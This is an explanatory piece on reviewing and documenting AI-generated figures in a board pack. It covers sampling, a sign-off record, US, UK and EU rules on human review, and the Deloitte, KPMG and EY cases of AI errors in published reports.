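Under the two-hour plan, the reviewer traces or recomputes about 24 of the board pack's 120 figures. If she then signs a line marked "Reviewed by", the directors may reasonably assume that she checked them all. A sentence beside her signature can prevent this:

> I traced or recomputed 24 of the 120 figures, corrected three that were wrong and removed a fourth. I did not trace the other 96 and tested them only for size and consistency, where I could.

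When the chief financial officer approves the pack, she makes a separate claim that it is fit to go to the directors as it stands. She can't judge that without knowing about the 96.

### A record for the board pack

The PCAOB's audit documentation standard, AS 1215, is a useful model for sign-off records. An experienced auditor with no connection to the job should be able to tell from the record what the team did and found, who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The standard doesn't bind someone reviewing a board pack, but their record should likewise let a colleague start at the 25th figure without rechecking the first 24.

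| Entry | What the reviewer wrote |
|---|---|
| Document | Second-quarter board pack, draft 2, 120 figures; name and version of the AI model |
| People | Preparer: financial analyst. Reviewer: financial controller. Approver: chief financial officer |
| Magnitude checks | All 120 figures for unit and sign; those in tables also for totals, links, trends and ratios; two headline figures estimated before opening the draft |
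| Traced or recomputed | 24 figures: the 15 ranked highest, 5 drawn at random, 4 related to errors (ticked on the marked copy) |
| Sources | Ledger as of 12 July, June bank statement, loan agreement |
| Errors found | Receivables of $36.8m instead of $38.6m (totals test); customers' payment time of 66 days instead of 69 (recomputed); interest cost of $850 instead of $850,000 (unit check); order backlog of $14.2m with no source (tracing) |
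| Corrections | First three corrected, backlog removed, totals rerun |
| Time spent | 120 minutes: 10 on estimates, 35 on other magnitude checks, 60 on tracing, 15 on following up errors |
| Left untraced | 96 figures, highlighted on the marked copy, including most of the commentary |
| Decision | Chief financial officer accepts the 96 for this meeting; none affects a vote |

If six figures were wrong, as in the earlier examples, two are still in the pack. The record can't show which two, but a director who is about to rely on a figure can use it to see whether anyone has traced that figure.

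The draft number and model version matter because a redraft can change figures the reviewer has already ticked. If she records honestly how long the checks took, the manager can use that to set next quarter's deadline. According to Goel, a well-configured system can automatically log its data sources, rule changes and users' overrides. The reviewer still has to record what she compared each figure with.

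Keeping the record also takes time, and five minutes spent on the form could have gone to tracing one or two more figures. *AI in audit* (2025), a paper on documentation from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), warns that over-documentation diverts time from work that would do more for quality. It also suggests that auditors may need to write less about a research tool if they check all of its outputs against the cited sources. The board pack's reviewer can't write less on that basis, because for 96 figures directors have only the magnitude checks and the AI's general reliability to go on.

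### Delaying the pack or cutting figures

Tracing the other 96 figures would take 4 hours and 48 minutes, which is hard to justify if none of them affects a decision. But the pack should wait for a shorter check of the affected figures if the debt ratio is close to the loan agreement's limit and she hasn't recomputed it, or if 12 untraced figures depend on an input she has just corrected.

Deleting figures is often quicker than checking them. Suppose two of the 96 figures are still wrong, and the directors don't need 30 of the 96. Deleting those 30 takes about five minutes and removes 0.6 wrong figures on average. Five minutes of tracing, at a 50% detection rate, would find about 0.02.

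She shouldn't cut a figure that the directors need just because she hasn't checked it. A pack without the debt ratio could mislead them more than one with a small error. She can instead check the figure, delay the pack or label the figure as untraced.

The FRC clearly labels the web version of its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). The page opens with a warning that an AI tool converted it from a PDF, that no human has verified the conversion and that readers should use the PDF as the official version. This label works because it directs readers to a reliable copy. A warning alone may do little, since warning Lijo's AI reviewers about an unverified number hardly helped.

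In a quarterly or annual report to the SEC, a note that staff had not traced some of the figures would not exempt those figures from the officers' certificate, which covers the whole report.

### Binding rules on human review

The main US rules require people to supervise, approve and keep evidence, but they don't say how many AI-generated figures someone must recompute.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of a US public company to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year. Under the SEC's rules, the company must keep evidence, including documentation, that reasonably supports the assessment. If the company counts the controller's review among those controls, it should be able to show what she compared, which differences she investigated and how she resolved them. The PCAOB's 2013 alert on management reviews makes clear that her initials alone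 would be weak evidence. A board pack generally falls outside these rules, unless the company relies on the same review for its published accounts.

PCAOB standards apply to auditors whether or not they use AI. The board has amended them for technology-assisted analysis, but CalCPA, an association of Californian accountants, notes that the amendments don't specifically cover AI. There is also no formal safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect a firm that followed them. In the UK, the FRC says auditors must document any AI tools they use on the audit file under ISA (UK) 230.

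The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. Its Rule 2210 requires a qualified principal, a type of licensed supervisor, to approve most communications to retail investors before the firm uses them. The rule applies equally to a brochure that an AI drafted. It doesn't prescribe how to check each number.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. In finance, the high-risk uses are mainly assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Drafting board packs is not listed as a high-risk use. The oversight duties will apply from 2 December 2027, after amendments that the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

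### Official advice

The FRC's 2026 guidance is the most detailed official advice on reviewing AI output in audits. It is for the central teams that develop AI tools in audit firms and adds no new legal duty. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) stresses that the human auditor remains accountable in all cases.

According to the FRC, reviewers should be competent to spot the tool's likely faults and should evaluate whether its output is complete, accurate and consistent with what they know about the company. They may need to form an independent view first. How much they review is a matter of professional judgment and depends on the risk that remains after the firm has designed and tested the tool and trained its staff, and on the harm an unnoticed error could do.

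Two invented examples show how far the answer can vary:

- **Summarising board minutes.** The tool points the auditor to the passages that matter most. The firm still requires her to read the minutes herself and confirm that the summary is complete and accurate.
- **Choosing contracts to test.** The tool scores each contract for the risk of misstated revenue, and auditors test those above a threshold. Nobody reviews the scores contract by contract. The auditor only considers whether the overall result fits her understanding of the company.

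The second example is close to a spot-check, but the imaginary firm justifies it by first testing the tool on contracts from different sectors, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and asking its technical experts to set the threshold. A finance team that has never measured its AI's error rate can't cite this example to defend leaving 96 figures untraced.

The PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) is weaker guidance, because it summarises conversations with audit firms and companies and carries a notice that it isn't a rule or a statement of the board. Some firms told the staff that whoever uses a generative AI tool remains responsible for the results, and that supervisors should review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other. The same diligence may not be enough, since earlier experiments found that people miss many errors in ordinary documents too. The comments are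 also more than two years old, and the firms mostly used these tools for research and administration at the time.

PCAOB officials have since made similar points. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the then acting chair warned that AI may erode auditors' scepticism and called for a "human-in-the-lead" model. Another official told Accounting Today that supervision and review will remain a key focus of inspections.

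FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) reminds brokerage firms that its existing rules apply to generative AI. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and have people review the results. The record above follows the advice on versions, though FINRA wrote it for brokers.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a 237-page report by Deloitte on the IT system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department paid A$440,000 for it. According to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, the report cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

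Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors. The first he noticed was a book attributed to a law professor at his university. He had never heard of it, and its title was outside her field. He recognised the error from what he already knew, much as a reviewer who knows a business may notice an impossible order backlog.

Deloitte then reviewed the report, confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The revised version disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a generative AI system. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed. Deloitte didn't answer when the Associated Press asked whether AI had caused the errors, but Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* attributes the errors to AI without qualification. Neither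 account explains who reviewed the first version or how long they had.

### KPMG's withdrawn report

KPMG International published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, examined the report's 45 citations in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Its investigators judged that only five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 seemed to refer to a real source but had a paraphrased title or other false details, and 12 were too vague to match to a source.

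GPTZero then checked whether the 33 sources it could identify supported the claims. It judged that 12 did, seven did in part and 14 did not. Even among the five accurate citations, only one fully supported its claim. For example, the report cited a real article about UBS's use of a Microsoft platform, but the article didn't describe the AI agents that KPMG said the bank was using. Another source used "agents" to mean people. A reviewer who checked only that each source existed would have missed these errors.

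GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding false citations, but the Financial Times verified some of the main errors and UBS called the claim about its AI agents "factually incorrect", according to Business Today's *KPMG pulls AI report after companies flag ‘made up’ case studies*. Swiss Federal Railways, Transport for London and NHS Greater Manchester also disputed what KPMG's report said about them.

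KPMG said that it expects staff to validate AI content and verify independent sources, and that employees may have breached its AI policies. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG double-checked the report. People Matters' *KPMG withdraws AI report after UBS, NHS and Swiss Railways dispute claims* reports that KPMG hasn't published the outcome of its internal review or explained how the errors got in. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the AI system and the extent of its involvement as unconfirmed.

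The Deloitte and KPMG cases are evidence that large firms with formal review policies can release work containing AI errors. They provide little evidence about figures, because the errors were mostly in references, quotations and case studies. A reference can't be checked against a ledger or a total, as a figure can. Neither case shows how often AI figures are wrong or how many errors a reviewer would catch by tracing the figures.

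GPTZero questioned a few of KPMG's numbers. The user numbers for Doctolib, a medical booking service, seemed to date from 2022, which would be an ordinary wrong-period error. KPMG also reported that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as "their top investment priority", while its survey of chief executives that month gave 71% for "a top investment priority". The two percentages may not conflict, since an executive can consider AI a top priority without ranking it first, and GPTZero acknowledges there may be a plausible explanation.

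### The nearest case of a wrong figure

The closest public case to a wrong AI-generated figure in a financial document is in a marketing report from EY Canada. An earlier article in the same series, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, found that the report used $200 billion for two different quantities. The executive summary of EY (2025) gives it as the value of all loyalty points worldwide and says 30% to 50% of them are unused, which would make the unused points worth $60 billion to $100 billion. Page 10 gives $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which implies a total of at least $400 billion.

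The second version cites a McKinsey report that doesn't exist. GPTZero found the same false reference in a blog post from six months earlier, so the AI may have copied it rather than made it up. EY withdrew its report in May 2026 and said it wasn't connected to any client project, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*.

Ghani, a finance manager writing in ACCA's magazine, argues that an analytical review would have caught the $200 billion error. He is probably right, if the reviewer had multiplied the total by the unused share. A search for "$200 billion" would have found two matching numbers, which would have seemed to confirm the figure. The multiplication would show only that the two claims conflict, and the reviewer would still need a real source to find the right figure.

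Ghani also lists the minimum a human review should cover. Four of his six items concern the process, such as using approved tools and tagging AI-generated text. Only the other two, verifying inputs and sources by hand and reviewing the figures analytically, would find a wrong number.

Errors in accounts and filings are harder to document, because the ledger is private and a company can correct a figure without saying that an AI produced it. In an article on corporate reporting, Morgan-Harrold describes a business that published wrong data after failing to check a language model's output sufficiently, and says the error affected how ratings agencies assessed the business. But he doesn't name the business or the figure, so readers can't verify the story. The executives who told Workiva that internal audits had found AI errors missed by earlier checks didn't publish examples either. The lack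 of a confirmed case is therefore weak evidence that such errors are rare.

### Responsibility without enough time

A company can name a reviewer, give her two hours for a check that takes six, and blame her when she misses an error. Critics of "human in the loop" policies object that such a reviewer takes the blame for errors she could not prevent.

The board pack supports much of this objection. If she spends both hours tracing 40 figures, four of the six errors are in the 80 she never traces. Fear of blame might help her recognise the one error she would otherwise have examined and accepted, but it can't help with those four. Magnitude checks may find some of them, though not the ones that look normal.

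Naming a reviewer still has some value. In Lijo's model, someone who expects only 60 minutes of personal trouble from an error that causes the company 600 minutes of trouble will check too little. Holding the reviewer responsible narrows that gap. It also discourages people from assuming that somebody else has checked. Avani Desai, the head of an assurance firm, guesses that people made that assumption in the Big Four cases, and in Accounting Today's *False info, real problems*, she calls it a problem of control design.

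Other people quoted in the article have different guesses. Donny Shimamoto, a consultant, thinks that staff failed to double-check and later reviewers missed it. Wenzel Reyes, who works for an audit-software company, suspects that reviewers trusted associates who were stressed and had no time to check every reference. None of them claims inside knowledge. Clearer responsibility would help if the others are right, but if Reyes is right, the work needs more time.

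People who fear blame may also record their checks less honestly. If the controller expects punishment for listing 96 untraced figures, she may write "reviewed" and leave out the list. The chief financial officer will then approve the pack without knowing the risk.

The article also reports general agreement that people can't verify every AI output, and that no rate of false information is acceptable in work for clients. With a fixed deadline, a firm can't meet that standard unless it sends out fewer figures. Someone has to be able to remove figures, find another reviewer or move the deadline, and a junior reviewer usually can't do any of these.

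It is fair to hold the reviewer responsible for the 24 figures she traced and for reporting that she didn't trace the other 96. Whoever set the deadline and approved the pack should answer for releasing those 96 untraced. The FRC divides responsibility for UK audits in a similar way, holding both the firm and the individual who signs the audit accountable for its quality.
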